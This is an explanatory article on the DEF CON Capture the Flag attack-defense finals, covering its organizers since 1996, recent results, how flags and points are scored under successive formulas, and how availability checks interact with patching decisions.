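# The DEF CON CTF attack-defense finals: how they are run and scored, and how they would rank AI attack agents

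## The contest and the groups that have run it

DEF CON is a hacker convention that meets in Las Vegas every summer. Since 1996 it has held a contest called Capture the Flag (CTF), and many players regard the finals as the world championship of competitive hacking. Hundreds of teams enter an online qualifier in the spring. The top teams, currently twelve, play each other over three days in August.

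Each finalist runs its own copy of the same set of programs, called services, which the organizers have deliberately written with security flaws. The format is called attack-defense because each team has to keep its own services working and may break into everyone else's. Each service contains a flag, a random string that only an intruder should be able to read. A team earns points by handing in another team's flag, which proves that it broke in.

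The organizers replace the flags at a fixed interval called a tick (or round). *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance* (Yam, 2016) reports 272 five-minute ticks in the 2014 finals. A flag from one tick earns nothing in the next, so a team that has found a way in must break in again every tick to keep scoring. It stops scoring when the victim installs a patch, a modified version of the service without the flaw. The easiest defense would be to switch the service off, so the organizers run an availability check to test whether each service still works. Players usually call it the "SLA check", after the service-level agreements in business contracts.

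### One service in play

SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) follows a service called Jukebooox through that year's finals, as seen by a player on the Friendly Maltese Citizens, the team that finished eighth. Jukebooox imitates a jukebox. A visitor uploads a song and plays it while simulated devices listen. The organizers released the service in three stages, the second 24 hours after the first.

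It arrived as a compiled program, meaning machine code without the human-readable source. Teams have to work out what such a program does before they can attack or repair it, and this work, called reverse engineering, takes up much of a DEF CON final. The new device was a laptop that recorded whatever the jukebox played onto a simulated hard disk and let the visitor download the recording.

The players spotted the flaw fairly quickly. After sixteen failed writes to the disk, the program freed the block of memory that described the disk but kept using it. This kind of bug, called a use-after-free, can let an attacker who gets their own data into the freed memory control what the program does. The team couldn't exploit it at first because nobody could make the disk fail.

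Teams can study a traffic capture, a recording of the data that reaches and leaves their services. The Maltese Citizens searched theirs with tulip, an open-source tool that marks the conversations in which one of the team's own flags went out, and found a sound file from another team. When they played it at the laptop, the disk failed as required. They learned only after the contest that certain sounds trip the shock sensor in a real hard drive, which then parks its heads and stops writing, and that the challenge imitated this. The player wondered whether any team had understood the mechanism, or whether some had just tried sound files until one worked.

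Starting from the captured file, the team built the rest of its own exploit (a working attack on a particular flaw) and began to collect flags. A script ran the team's exploits against every opponent each tick and submitted whatever came back. Stage one had required knowledge of audio modulation that nobody on the team had, so the team did less of the work itself. Like many teams, it used what players call a replay, copying a working exploit from the traffic and running it against the others.

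The team learned a lot from its rivals' attacks, but those attacks would keep capturing its flags until it fixed the flaw in its own copy. In principle, the fix for this kind of flaw is small. The program must stop using the disk's memory after freeing it, and recording must still work, or the service fails its availability check. In 2025 every team could see every other team's patches, so teams could copy defenses as well as attacks, though some teams hid back doors in their patches. When the tick ended, the organizers put new flags into every copy, and each team that had not yet patched could lose another. Stage three required attack code written in a particular musical key, but by then the Maltese Citizens were busy with other services and spent little time on it.

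The qualifier uses the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. Teams choose from a board of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering. Solving a puzzle reveals a flag, which the team submits once for a set number of points. Teams have nothing to defend and cannot watch how their rivals solve a puzzle, so a team can qualify on puzzle-solving alone and not face a live opponent until the finals in Las Vegas.

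Teams have also reached the finals without going through the qualifier. According to Yam's list, twelve of the twenty finalists in 2014 came through the qualifier, seven by winning another contest, and one as defending champion.

### The organizers

DEF CON hands the contest to an outside group, which runs it for some years and writes both the rules and the services. The names and years below are from DEF CON's own list.

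| Years | Organizer | Best-known change |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | Volunteers ("The People" on DEF CON's list) | The starting point: teams brought their own servers |
| 2002–2004 | Ghetto Hackers | Every team gets the same flawed system, and a machine keeps score |
| 2005–2008 | Kenshoto | Flaws written specially for the contest |
| 2009–2012 | DDTek | Growth to twenty finalists |
| 2013–2017 | Legitimate Business Syndicate | Zero-sum scoring, with a fixed stock of flags |
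| 2018–2021 | Order of the Overflow | King of the Hill tasks |
| 2022–2025 | Nautilus Institute | LiveCTF, a bracket of one-against-one matches |
| 2026– | Benevolent Bureau of Birds | A "rebate" on stolen flags |

The evidence for these rows is uneven, and weakest for the first rows. In *A Brief History of CTF*, a speaker who played in ten years of finals worried that much of the community's past is still folklore. Accounts of who won the first contest conflict. According to *The first defcons* (2006), a short blog post, the founder of the security company nCircle believed that he did, while Jeff Moss, who founded DEF CON, remembered A.J. Reznor winning the first two contests with a keyboard and no monitor, having memorized the whole attack. Players tell similar anecdotes in the forum thread *Hacker Capture The Flag*, including one in which somebody hides in a box to get into the server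 room after dark.

CTF Wiki describes early contests without clear rules, in which teams prepared their own targets. In *Defcon Capture the Flag*, Cowan, Arnold and colleagues blamed this for the dull scores. Teams brought well-hardened servers that did not have to do anything in particular, hardly anyone broke into them, and judges awarded "style points" for creative break-ins.

The Ghetto Hackers changed the format in 2002, when Cowan and colleagues competed and came second of eight teams. Every team received a CD with the same system, full of security holes, and a score server repeatedly checked whether each team's services still worked. *The DEFCON CTF VM* (Fuzyll, 2016) dates the current format to that year. The shared vulnerable system does date from then, but attackers scored by overwriting a victim's flag with their own and earned nothing for stealing one. By 2004, teams did score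 by stealing flags. *Hack . . . hack back . . . repeat* (Thayer, 2004), by a member of that year's winning team, describes stealing strings from rival servers and submitting them to the scoring system for credit.

In *Defcon Capture the Flag registration is open* (2005), Kenshoto told prospective players that the flaws would be custom-written, so archives of published exploits would not help them. Fuzyll credits the group with turning the game towards compiled programs and patching. *DefCon CTF 2008 Overview* (2008), a player's notes, describes a game close to today's finals, in which every server ran near-identical services and the organizers renewed the secrets in each scoring phase and regularly polled every service. The 2008 game also still rewarded overwriting secrets. DEF CON later praised Kenshoto for making the contest a spectator sport, although Cowan and colleagues had already described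 a stock-ticker scoreboard with music in 2002.

DDTek's row is the weakest of the named groups. Its notice in Vulc@n (2009), *Defcon 17 CTF Qualifier announced dispite conficker*, offers places to the nine best groups from an online qualifier and to the reigning champion, but qualifying was not new, since The Dark Tangent (2005) (Moss's handle) had mentioned preliminary rounds four years earlier. A player's account does support a change in size. Routards, the blog of a competing team, called the smoothly run 2012 game of twenty teams of eight a "first time ever". DDTek did not enlarge the event alone, however, as The Dark Tangent (2012), in *DEF CON 20 Capture the Flag Announcement*, wrote of working with DDTek "and other CTF organizers" to do so.

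From 2013 on, most of the contest's history comes from the organizers' own writing. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2013) explained that its first finals began with 50,000 flags, 2,500 for each of twenty teams, and that the total stayed the same as flags changed hands. The group also regularly published its code after each game, which is partly why Fuzyll, who spent six years collecting surviving material from the contest, concentrated on the years before the group took over. For its last finals, in 2017, the group invented a computer architecture, cLEMENCy, so that teams' existing tools would not work. In Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Building DEF CON CTF* (2017), a member recalls telling the others about this plan when joining in January 2014.

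The Order of the Overflow's 2018 rules, *A New Order for a New Era*, introduce King of the Hill as a second type of service alongside the usual attack-defense type. They also move control of the servers from the teams to the organizers, who test and install every patch. In *The Order of the Overflow*, the group's application to run the contest, Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe claim that DEF CON introduced the Jeopardy board, the qualifier and zero-sum scoring to the whole field. That may well be true, but they were writing to the people who would choose the organizers, and a footnote jokes about whether flattery would help.

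LiveCTF dates from 2022, the Nautilus Institute's first year, according to SRLabs' player. DEF CON's results page credits the 2023 bracket to a separate group, "friends over at LiveCTF", which Nautilus hosted as a challenge inside its own game. *A Brief History of CTF* traces live matches back to the hacker GeoHot, some years before LiveCTF.

DEF CON announced in spring 2026 that the Benevolent Bureau of Birds would take over the contest that year. Its members had won the previous four finals as the Maple Mallard Magistrates, an alliance of Carnegie Mellon University's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, the University of British Columbia's Maple Bacon, and The Duck, from the company Theori. Georgia Tech reported that the group offered a rebate, which let a team win back part of the points it lost for a stolen flag if it could find that flag in its recorded traffic.

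### The finals as they stand

The finals have had twelve teams since at least 2023, which is a small field by the contest's standards. The Ghetto Hackers had eight teams, but DDTek and Legitimate Business Syndicate each had twenty. The Order of the Overflow began with 24 (*DEF CON CTF 2018*, 2018) and was down to sixteen in 2021, when teams could play on site or online.

Reaching the finals has become unlikely for most teams, but the odds are hard to state. Lee Kyung-tae (2026), writing for the Korean agency Newspim, gives 686 teams for the May 2026 qualifier. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight* gives more than 2,300 for 2025. A fall of two-thirds in one year seems unlikely, and the two figures may count different things, such as teams that signed up and teams that solved at least one challenge.

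In 2025 the game network was open from 10:00 to 17:00 on the first two days and from 10:00 to noon on the last, sixteen hours in all. The 2026 hours were nearly the same, with about two and a half hours on the last day. That is much less than the 36 hours without a break that Thayer played in 2004, but teams still work through the night, reading programs and preparing exploits and patches for the morning.

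Only a fraction of each team sits in the contest hall, at a single table connected to the game network. Most of the Maltese Citizens played from a hotel suite, and the team set up a VPN so that members elsewhere could join in. The player writes of thirty or more people on a team. Organizers used to try to limit numbers. In 2004, by Thayer's account, rosters exceeded twenty despite a nominal limit of fifteen. In 2008, Kenshoto allowed ten people at the table but set no limit on the rest of the team. Now whole teams merge for the finals, and Blue Water's 2026 roster drew players from six teams. The extra people help because many services need attention at once.

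Attack-defense makes up most of the finals, but there are also King of the Hill tasks. In these, all the teams work on the same problem for several hours instead of breaking into each other's services. The organizers rank the solutions each round and change the problem as they go. In an example from SRLabs' player, teams write the shortest attack code that will read a flag, and the organizers forbid more byte values each round, so a solution that led one round may be useless in the next.

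LiveCTF is a knockout bracket in which two players from different teams compete head-to-head in each match, with commentary on YouTube. The puzzles are Jeopardy-style, and a top player should solve one in less than about an hour. Teams know the category beforehand and can pick their specialist. The results count toward the finals score, and Carnegie Mellon reports that they narrowed the Magistrates' lead in 2025. Blue Water won the bracket that year, with an AI agent solving the puzzles in three of the five matches.

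That description is based on the 2025 contest. For 2026, Lee confirms the attack-defense format and notes that the finals allowed AI without restriction. Georgia Tech lists services that included the 1994 Netscape Navigator browser, which teams had to protect; a programming language made of bird emoji; and a "bot battleground", which sounds like King of the Hill. Georgia Tech doesn't mention a LiveCTF bracket.

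### Results in 2025 and 2026

The Maple Mallard Magistrates won in 2025, their fourth title in a row and the ninth for Plaid Parliament of Pwning. CTFtime (2025), a site that tracks CTF contests, lists the full standings.

| Place | Team (2025) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maple Mallard Magistrates | 976,068 |
| 2 | Blue Water | 837,676 |
| 3 | SuperDiceCode | 541,693 |
| 4 | Nu1L | 496,550 |
| 5 | RePokemonedCollections | 479,315 |
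| 6 | mhackeroni | 478,209 |
| 7 | kalmarunionen | 384,659 |
| 8 | Friendly Maltese Citizens | 361,790 |
| 9 | KuK Hofhackerei | 347,154 |
| 10 | cold fusion | 306,360 |
| 11 | Shellphish | 287,700 |
| 12 | organizers (a competing team of that name) | 270,525 |

The previous champions ran the 2026 contest, and Blue Water won it with 578,103 points. The team 0x4b52 came second with 454,797, and SuperDiceCodeLovers came third with 425,686. These scores come from Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, but Lee's report, which focuses on the Korean teams, lists the same teams in second and third. It also names Cold Fusion, Jinddabi's, The Seoul Sauna Shogunate and D0kdo as finalists but doesn't give their places.

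Blue Water beat the runner-up by about 27 percent, compared with about 17 percent for the Magistrates a year earlier. Point totals are not comparable across years. The Magistrates won with 9,801 points in 2023 and almost a hundred times as many in 2025.

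## Issuing flags and counting points

Each organizer writes its own rules for turning stolen flags into points, so two finals with similar play can end with totals as different as 900 and 900,000. The rules for the flags themselves have changed much less.

### Flags that expire

In the 2018 finals, run by the Order of the Overflow, a flag was a 48-character string of digits and capital letters. The scoring server can match each string to one team, one service and one tick. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013) let each team submit each flag only once.

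Because flags expire, most of the reward for an exploit comes from keeping it working while other teams try to block it. Suppose sixteen teams are playing, as in 2020, and one finds a way into a service on all fifteen rival machines. It captures fifteen flags if it gets in once, but 600 if it gets in every tick for forty ticks. Expiry also gives a victim a reason to patch after a theft, since the patch protects later flags, whereas it would protect nothing if flags never changed.

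The security firm OtterSec argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that scores on a fixed set of puzzles have a ceiling, and that AI may be close to it. Near the ceiling, the remaining differences between teams come mostly from luck or from how much AI computation they can pay for. OtterSec considers attack-defense a good step away from this problem. A team could in principle steal every flag in every tick, but only if all of its opponents failed to stop it each time.

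Ticks have lasted between about four and ten minutes. In 2020 the organizers cut one team off from the game for about six minutes, which was roughly one tick according to the Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*. The 2021 game ran for 328 ticks. The Order of the Overflow (2021) had scheduled 24 hours of play, so a tick averaged about 4.4 minutes if play ran to schedule. Both figures are close to the five minutes Yam reports for 2014. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote of rounds "order of ten minutes" in their application, which was probably a loose figure. In 2013 the organizers reserved the right to change the tick length during the game.

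Short ticks favor teams whose attacks are automated and dependable. With six-minute ticks and fifteen opponents, a team that attacks one machine after another has 24 seconds for each, and less if it is attacking several services. Long ticks help teams with unreliable exploits, because one success earns the flag even after many failed attempts. An exploit that needs a minute per attempt and works one time in five will get the flag in about 67 percent of five-minute ticks and 89 percent of ten-minute ticks. Long ticks also hurt a defender who patches a little too late, since a single break-in in the first minute loses as many points as one that lasts the whole tick.

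### Zero-sum scoring

Players' accounts of the finals before 2013 explain what counted toward the score more clearly than how much each part counted. The earliest written scoring formulas are from Legitimate Business Syndicate.

The Syndicate called the secret string a "token" and used "flag" for a point on the scoreboard, so the 2,500 flags each team had at the start of the 2013 game were points. A team lost some of its flags when other teams stole one of its tokens, and the teams that stole it shared those flags.

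Let $N$ be the number of teams, $k$ the number of teams that submit the victim's flag for one service in one tick, and $R$ the points the victim has left to lose. The victim's loss $L$ and each thief's gain $g$ are

$$L = \min(N-1,\ R), \qquad g = \left\lfloor \frac{L}{k} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean the division rounds down. With twenty teams, a victim can lose at most 19 points per service per tick. If one team steals the flag, it gets all 19, and if three teams do, each gets 6 and 1 is left over. The maximum equals the number of rival teams, so each still gets a whole point if all of them steal the flag.

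Genovese, a member of the Syndicate, gives the general rule of N−1 in the 2016 talk *Capture the Flag* and adds that the organizers redistribute the remainders. By then, a team whose service was down lost twice as much as a team that had its flag stolen.

Splitting the points makes an exploit worth less to each team as more teams use it. A team gets 19 points per victim if it is the only one using the exploit, 9 if a second team also uses it, and 1 if ten teams do. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals* calls this a reward for novelty and says the rule worked especially well in 2017, when teams could read one another's patches.

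The drawback is that a team can run out of points. The 2013 game had six services. A team that lost flags on one of them in every round, and won nothing back, would have used up its 2,500 points in 132 rounds, about half the game. A team that lost flags on all six would have lost 114 points a round and run out after 22 rounds, which is less than two hours with five-minute rounds. Doubling the length of a round would double that time, so the organizers' choice of round length also determines how long a weak team's points last.

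According to Legitimate Business Syndicate, eight of the twenty teams in 2013 finished with zero points and a ninth with 12. The Syndicate considered anything under fifty points a rounding error. The Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) won with 15,002 points, 30 percent of all the points in the game.

In Roptimus' *A BS Analysis Based on Legit Data* (2014), a group that hoped to reach the finals audited the scoring database from that game. Teams had submitted 18,880 strings over 263 rounds, and 6,089 of them, nearly a third, moved no points. The group assumed that the victims had no points left. A few of these submissions may have earned nothing for another reason, such as too many teams splitting a victim's few remaining points, but the group's explanation broadly fits the final standings.

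The leaders also faced what the Syndicate called "a terrible calculus". Attacking a team with few points brought in little, but the teams with many points were the most likely to spot the attack, copy it and use it themselves, which reduced everyone's share. Teams that attacked well but neglected their defenses lost points faster than they could win them back.

Fourteen teams reduced their losses by submitting their own flags, which the 2013 rules did not prevent. If one rival had stolen a team's flag, the rival would normally take 19 points. If the victim also submitted the flag, the two split the points, 9 each with 1 left over, so the victim lost 10 instead of 19 and the rival gained 9 instead of 19. Men in Black Hats did this more than all the other teams combined. Roptimus estimated that the team saved over 200 points this way and kept its rivals from gaining over 200 more. The team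 finished second, 817 points ahead of third place, so the tactic probably did not decide its rank. The Order of the Overflow's later rules exclude a team's own flags.

Teams also lost points that didn't divide evenly among those who stole a flag. In 2013 an error left these points with the organizers, who ended the game holding 7,628 points, 15 percent of the supply. The loss was largest when many teams stole the same flag, since ten teams splitting 19 points get one each and leave 9.

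Without bins, a team could lose all its points through one vulnerable service, so the Syndicate's rules put each stolen point into a bin for the service it came from. Only an attack on that service was supposed to be able to take the point again. Roptimus doubted that the bins worked in 2013, because the database tied points to teams and not to services. One point changed hands 144 times, and in a single round it passed through all six services.

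By 2015 each team had a separate pile for each service. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2015 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2015) shows the effect: the team lcbc ended with no points on one service and 39 on another, but still had more than 1,200 on each of four others. The Syndicate had also added a secret team to collect remainders. On six of the eight services it finished with two points or fewer, so the leak of 2013 was gone. On the other two it held 18,455 and 19,055 points, while lcbc, Shellphish and Dragon Sector had 300 or fewer. The secret team ran a private copy of each service, so it may have collected points when no other team's copy was passing the availability check, but this is a guess.

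### The Order's formula

The members of the Order of the Overflow had described zero-sum scoring, in their application, as a way to prevent a runaway, meaning a game in which one team pulls so far ahead that the rest of the play hardly matters. They dropped it anyway in their first year. The Order of the Overflow (2020) later gave the reasons. Slower teams quickly ran out of points, which was frustrating for everyone but the top teams, and the top of the scoreboard became locked. It was also hard to say what a flag was worth, because that depended on whether the victim had any points left. (The post says that a flag stolen early might be worth less than one stolen late. That looks like a slip, since victims go broke late.)

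The 2013 results support the complaint about slow teams. A team with nothing left also has little reason to patch, because it can't lose any more. The complaint applies less to 2015, when a team could lose everything on one service and still have plenty to defend on the next.

The Order replaced the shared stock with three separate counts, each of which only goes up.

- Attack ($A$): one point for every flag stolen from another team. In 2020 and 2021 a flag taken through a stealth port, whose traffic the victim could not see, counted half.
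- Defense ($D$): one point per service for every tick in which somebody else lost a flag on that service and you did not.
- King of the Hill ($K$): in each tick, 10 points for the best solution, then 6, 3, 2 and 1 down to fifth place. Tied teams all get the full amount.

Each count is then divided by the highest count any team reached in that category. In 2018 and 2019 attack and defense each made up 40 percent of the result and King of the Hill 20 percent, so the score of team $i$ was

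$$S_i = 1000\left(0.4\,\frac{A_i}{A_{\max}} + 0.4\,\frac{D_i}{D_{\max}} + 0.2\,\frac{K_i}{K_{\max}}\right)$$

In 2020 and 2021 the category weights were 35, 35 and 30. Only a team that led all three categories could score 1,000. The Order of the Overflow (2019) reported 973 for PPP and 772 for the runner-up, so PPP must have led or nearly led every category that year.

The defense point depends on what happens to other teams, so a perfect patch earns nothing on a service that nobody attacks. When every team is losing flags on a service, nobody gets the point. An attacker that steals flags from all its rivals gets it, because its own copy of the service is the only one that has not lost a flag. An attacker that steals from only one team gives a defense point to every team it left alone, including any that had not patched. So a team with an exploit has a reason to use it on everyone at once.

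The formula doesn't show how much a flag is worth relative to a defense point, but the published 2018 scores do. Every attack score that year is a whole multiple of 400/2,421, every defense score is a whole multiple of 400/222, and every King of the Hill score is a whole multiple of 200/914. The best attacking team therefore stole 2,421 flags, the best defending team collected 222 defense points, and the best King of the Hill team earned 914 points.

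| Event in 2018 | Effect on the final score | Equivalent in stolen flags |
|---|---|---|
| One stolen flag | 0.165 | 1 |
| One defense point | 1.80 | 10.9 |
| First place in a King of the Hill tick | 2.19 | 13.2 |
| One flag from each of the 23 opponents | 3.80 | 23 |

Keeping one service safe for one tick was therefore worth about eleven stolen flags. Captains could not have known this ratio when choosing between a patch and an exploit, because it depended on the final maximums. The Order had objected that zero-sum scoring gave no easy measure of a flag's value, and its own system only partly fixed that. Each flag added the same amount to a team's attack count, but that count affected the result less whenever the leader stole more.

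Slower teams did better than they had in 2013. In 2018 the team pasten stole twelve flags in three days and placed 23rd of 24, but it still finished with 264 points out of 1,000, almost all of them for defense.

### Runaways and the flag limit

With no stock to run out, a strong attack could keep earning points until victims closed the hole. The Order saw this happen in its first finals. It worried that, because the services vary a great deal, runaway scoring on one of them could make a particular skill count for far more than the organizers intended, though it did not think runaway scoring was bad in itself.

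Dividing by the leader's count makes the problem worse. Say the leader has 1,200 flags and your team has 900. With attack weighted at 40 percent, your attack score is 300 points. If the leader then steals another 600 flags from other teams through a single service, your score drops to 200, although nobody has stolen any flags from you.

The first control on this was retirement, which took a service out of the game so that its flags stopped counting. In 2018 each service began green on the scoreboard. It turned yellow when a team first exploited it, orange after several teams had exploited it heavily or play had settled down, and red when the organizers considered it played out and could retire it. By 2020 the Order had promised at least two hours in each of the yellow, orange and red stages, so a service that went through all three would last at least six hours after the first theft. With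 six-minute ticks, that is enough time for one team to take 900 flags from fifteen opponents.

That year the Order added a limit that closed a service to every team once any one team had stolen 600 flags from it. A team that steals a flag from each of its fifteen opponents every tick reaches 600 in 40 ticks, or about four hours. If ten of the opponents have patched the service, the same team needs 120 ticks, or twelve hours of play. The limit therefore mattered mainly when most teams could not find a fix.

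The rule kept the value of a flag constant and meant that a team with no exploit could fall at most 600 flags behind any single rival on that service. It also put teams that developed their exploits late at a disadvantage. A second team that worked out the attack twenty ticks after the first could have at most 300 flags when the service closed, and a third team might have only just finished its exploit, too late to use it. The limit counted flags, not points, so a team that relied entirely on the stealth port would have only 300 points from the service when it closed.

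The Order had built some services in several stages, with many flaws that teams were meant to find over a day or more. Several times in 2020, one team captured so many flags with an early flaw that the service reached the 600-flag limit and was retired before anyone reached the deeper flaws. The Order regretted this. For 2021 it set a limit for each service and committed to those limits in advance, and it put a few services through the colored stages instead.

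### The 2018 result under other weights

Organizers who record flag thefts separately from points can recalculate the score under different rules. Legitimate Business Syndicate built its scoring system this way so that it could correct for faults later, and the Order invited outsiders to recalculate its results. The 2018 final is a good one to rescore because the top two teams had different strengths.

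DEFKOR00T led in attack, with 400 points to PPP's 314.25. PPP led in defense, 400 to 376.577, and in King of the Hill, 200 to 163.676. The Order of the Overflow published totals of 940 and 914, so DEFKOR00T won by 26 points.

Multiplying the attack and defense scores by 35/40 and the King of the Hill scores by 30/20 gives them the weights used in 2020 and 2021.

- DEFKOR00T: 350 + 329.505 + 245.514 = 925.02
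- PPP: 274.969 + 350 + 300 = 924.97

DEFKOR00T still wins, by five hundredths of a point. A single flag would be worth 0.14 points at these weights, so PPP would have won the title by stealing one more. The two teams tie at 925 when their scores are rounded to whole numbers, as on the published scoreboard. PPP overtakes DEFKOR00T if the weight of King of the Hill rises above 30.02 percent and attack and defense share the rest equally.

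The calculation shows how much the choice of weights can matter between two evenly matched teams. It doesn't show who would have won under 35/35/30, because the teams might have assigned their players differently if they had known those weights. In 2020, under the new weights, A\*0\*E beat PPP by 970 to 968.

Further down the ranking, teams' places depend heavily on King of the Hill. The table gives each team's place and score under the actual weights, under the later weights, and without King of the Hill, with the other two categories worth half each.

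| Team (2018) | 40/40/20 | 35/35/30 | Attack and defense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00T | 1st (940) | 1st (925.02) | 1st (971) |
| PPP | 2nd (914) | 2nd (924.97) | 2nd (893) |
| HITCON | 3rd (726) | 3rd (751) | 5th (678) |
| A0E | 4th (712) | 5th (647) | 3rd (844) |
| Sauercloud | 5th (672) | 4th (692) | 7th (634) |
| Tea Deliverers | 6th (616) | 6th (563) | 4th (724) |
| mhackeroni | 7th (547) | 7th (488) | 6th (667) |
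| binja | 8th (518) | 8th (485) | 8th (586) |
| Dragon Sector | 9th (398) | 9th (435) | 22nd (327) |
| RPISEC | 10th (397) | 11th (352) | 9th (490) |
| Samurai | 11th (396) | 10th (388) | 17th (414) |

Without King of the Hill, DEFKOR00T's lead grows to 78 points and nineteen of the 24 teams change places, all but the top two, binja and the bottom two. A0E tied PPP for the best defense and had the third-best attack but scored only 37 of a possible 200 points in King of the Hill, so it takes third place from HITCON. Dragon Sector falls thirteen places because it earned more than a third of its points in King of the Hill. Most teams in the middle of the table move up only because Dragon Sector and Samurai drop below them.

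Which ranking is fairer depends on what the contest is for. King of the Hill rewards the best solution to a shared problem, and a team can do well at it without breaking into a rival's service or fixing its own. The last column is probably the better guide to which team is best at attack-defense.

### Nautilus and the Birds

Much less is public about how the Nautilus Institute counted points. The SRLabs player lists three ways to earn them in the 2025 game, which are stealing flags, defending one's own services and keeping them fully operational, but doesn't give their weights. Unlike the Nautilus Institute, the Order gave no points for uptime.

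CTFtime (2024) lists the 2024 winner with 5,943 points, less than a hundredth of the winning total in 2025, but the spread between the teams changed far less. The runner-up had 86 percent of the winner's score in both years, and the tenth team had 41 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. In the Order's 2018 game the tenth team had 42 percent of the winner's score, but in the zero-sum game of 2013 it had 3 percent. Nautilus's system therefore probably let points build up over the game, as the Order's did, without draining the weaker teams' scores. This can't be confirmed from the scores alone, especially as they also include King of the Hill and LiveCTF.

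In 2026, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds changed how many points a team lost when its flag was stolen. Under the Order, the team lost only that tick's defense point, whether one rival stole the flag or fifteen did. The Birds' rebate implies that a victim lost points for each stolen flag, as in the Syndicate's games, but the thief didn't necessarily receive the same points. According to Georgia Tech, one member of the winning team built and ran a service just to handle the rebates. Georgia Tech doesn't say how many points a team lost per stolen flag or what share the rebate returned.

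## Checking that patched services still work

All of these formulas reward a team for keeping its flags, and a team could keep them all by switching off its services as soon as it received them, without reading any code. If every team did this, there would be nothing left to attack. In *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), the organizers, the Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), conclude that they have to build and run availability checks and count them in the score, or attackers will never get a chance at a vulnerable service.

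### What a check does

A check is a script that uses the service as an ordinary user would. For the 2025 jukebox, it might upload a song, play it at the simulated laptop, download the recording and compare it with what a working copy returns. It can also store something in one tick and retrieve it in a later one, which catches services that accept requests without carrying them out.

Organizers also call such a script a poller. In *DEFCON 25 CTF Finals*, Fuzyll describes writing one for a service in the 2017 game. The script had to exercise the service's logic so that a team couldn't avoid an exploit by removing the feature that contained the flaw. For instance, if a team disabled recording in the jukebox, its disk bug could no longer be exploited, but a script that only checked for the menu would still pass the service. Fuzyll ran into so many bugs while writing the poller that the service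 almost didn't make it into the game.

The check also has to look like everybody else's connections, or a defender could serve it properly and turn everyone else away. The crudest way to do this is by network address, and *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2018) lists blocking opponents' addresses among the defenses that LegitBS had to rule out. In the 2016 finals, the scoring system launched the attacks itself and mixed them in with its own checks, so defenders could not tell the two apart by where a connection came from.

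Teams can sometimes still tell a check from an attack by what the visitor asks for. A 2017 service called Rubix took 54 Rubik's cube instructions, turned them into machine code and ran the result. The check tested that this worked, so a team couldn't simply refuse to run a visitor's code, as a defender usually would. Teams wrote filters that let "good" code through or stopped "evil" code, and attackers rewrote their code until the filters accepted it.

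Checks also fail for reasons unrelated to the team. In 2013 the checks were separate scripts, mostly in Python and Perl, which the main scoring program ran every round. According to LegitBS's *A Legit Analysis* (2014), a reply to the Roptimus audit, the organizers also ran them against a private copy of each service that no team could reach. When a private copy failed, the fault had to be the organizers', so they excused the teams that had failed with it. The private copies failed 16 checks in the first 99 rounds, which is about 4 percent if four services were live throughout and more if fewer were.

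The private copy catches a bug that hits every team at once. It helps less when a script times out on only one team's machine, because that looks the same as the team breaking its own service. LegitBS also had little time for each check, because on the first day it ran them one after another. With six services, twenty teams and its own copy, that would have meant 126 checks in a five-minute round, or under two and a half seconds for each. Overnight it rewrote the system to run twenty at a time. The following year, according to its *Final Scores* (2014), LegitBS had to recalculate scores for teams that had failed checks because of the organizers' hardware.

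### When a failed check costs points

In the 2013 finals, a team lost 19 flags on the scoreboard when its service failed a check, the same number it lost when somebody stole its token. LegitBS divided those flags among the teams whose copy of the service passed. A team losing 19 flags a tick to theft could therefore switch the service off without increasing its losses.

Switching the service off could even leave you better off. Suppose only one rival is stealing from you. You lose 19 and the thief gains 19, so you fall 38 behind the thief. If you switch off, you still lose 19, but the nineteen other teams get one each, so you fall only 20 behind each of them. The table shows how far you fall behind in one tick with twenty teams, assuming every other team's copy is working.

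| What happens to your service | You lose | You fall behind the thief by | You fall behind everyone else by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival steals the flag | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| It fails the check (2013 penalty) | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| It fails the check (doubled penalty) | 38 | 40 | 40 |

In 2013, switching off a service was a good defense for a team fighting one close rival. Genovese's slides from January 2016 give a doubled penalty of 2(N−1) flags, so the change probably came in 2014 or 2015. If LegitBS still shared out the lost flags as before, a team that switched off a service after the change lost slightly more ground to a lone thief than it would have by letting the theft happen, and about twice as much ground to every other team.

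The penalty also applies to teams that are trying to fix a vulnerability, because the checker treats a patch that breaks a feature the same as a service that has been shut down. A captain with a risky patch therefore has to estimate how much flag theft it must prevent to outweigh the possible penalty.

Say rivals are stealing from the service in every tick. The team installs a patch, the service fails its check for $k$ ticks while the team repairs the patch, and then it works and is safe for the $m$ ticks that remain. Doing nothing would have cost $(N-1)(k+m)$ flags. The patch costs $2(N-1)k$. So it pays when

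$$2(N-1)k < (N-1)(k+m), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m > k$$

The number of teams cancels out. If a patch takes a service down for $k$ ticks, it has to prevent more than $2k$ ticks of theft in total to be worthwhile. The outage itself prevents $k$ of them, because nobody can steal from a service that is down, so the patch has to prevent more than $k$ further ticks of theft afterwards. With five-minute ticks, a patch that causes three failed ticks needs more than 15 minutes of safe running afterwards to make up for them. It can therefore be worthwhile in the morning but not ten minutes before the end.

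This assumes that rivals can't steal from a service that is down. Genovese's slide only has the words "can't steal" beside a failed check, which could also mean that the failing team can't steal. The drawing makes the first reading more likely, since it shows Shellphish stealing from a PPP service and then failing to when that service goes down. LegitBS also wrote in 2014 that a team could still receive other teams' flags after failing a check. If the ban did apply to the failing team, that team would also lose whatever points it was earning by stealing. A team that was the only one stealing from each of five rivals would then need more than $6k$ safe ticks to make up for $k$ failed ones.

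Other assumptions matter more in practice:

- If the thieves get in only half the time, there is less theft to prevent, and the patch needs more than $3k$ safe ticks.
- A bad patch can break a feature and leave the hole open. The team then pays for theft and downtime together, $3(N-1)$ a tick, and needs more than $2k$ safe ticks.
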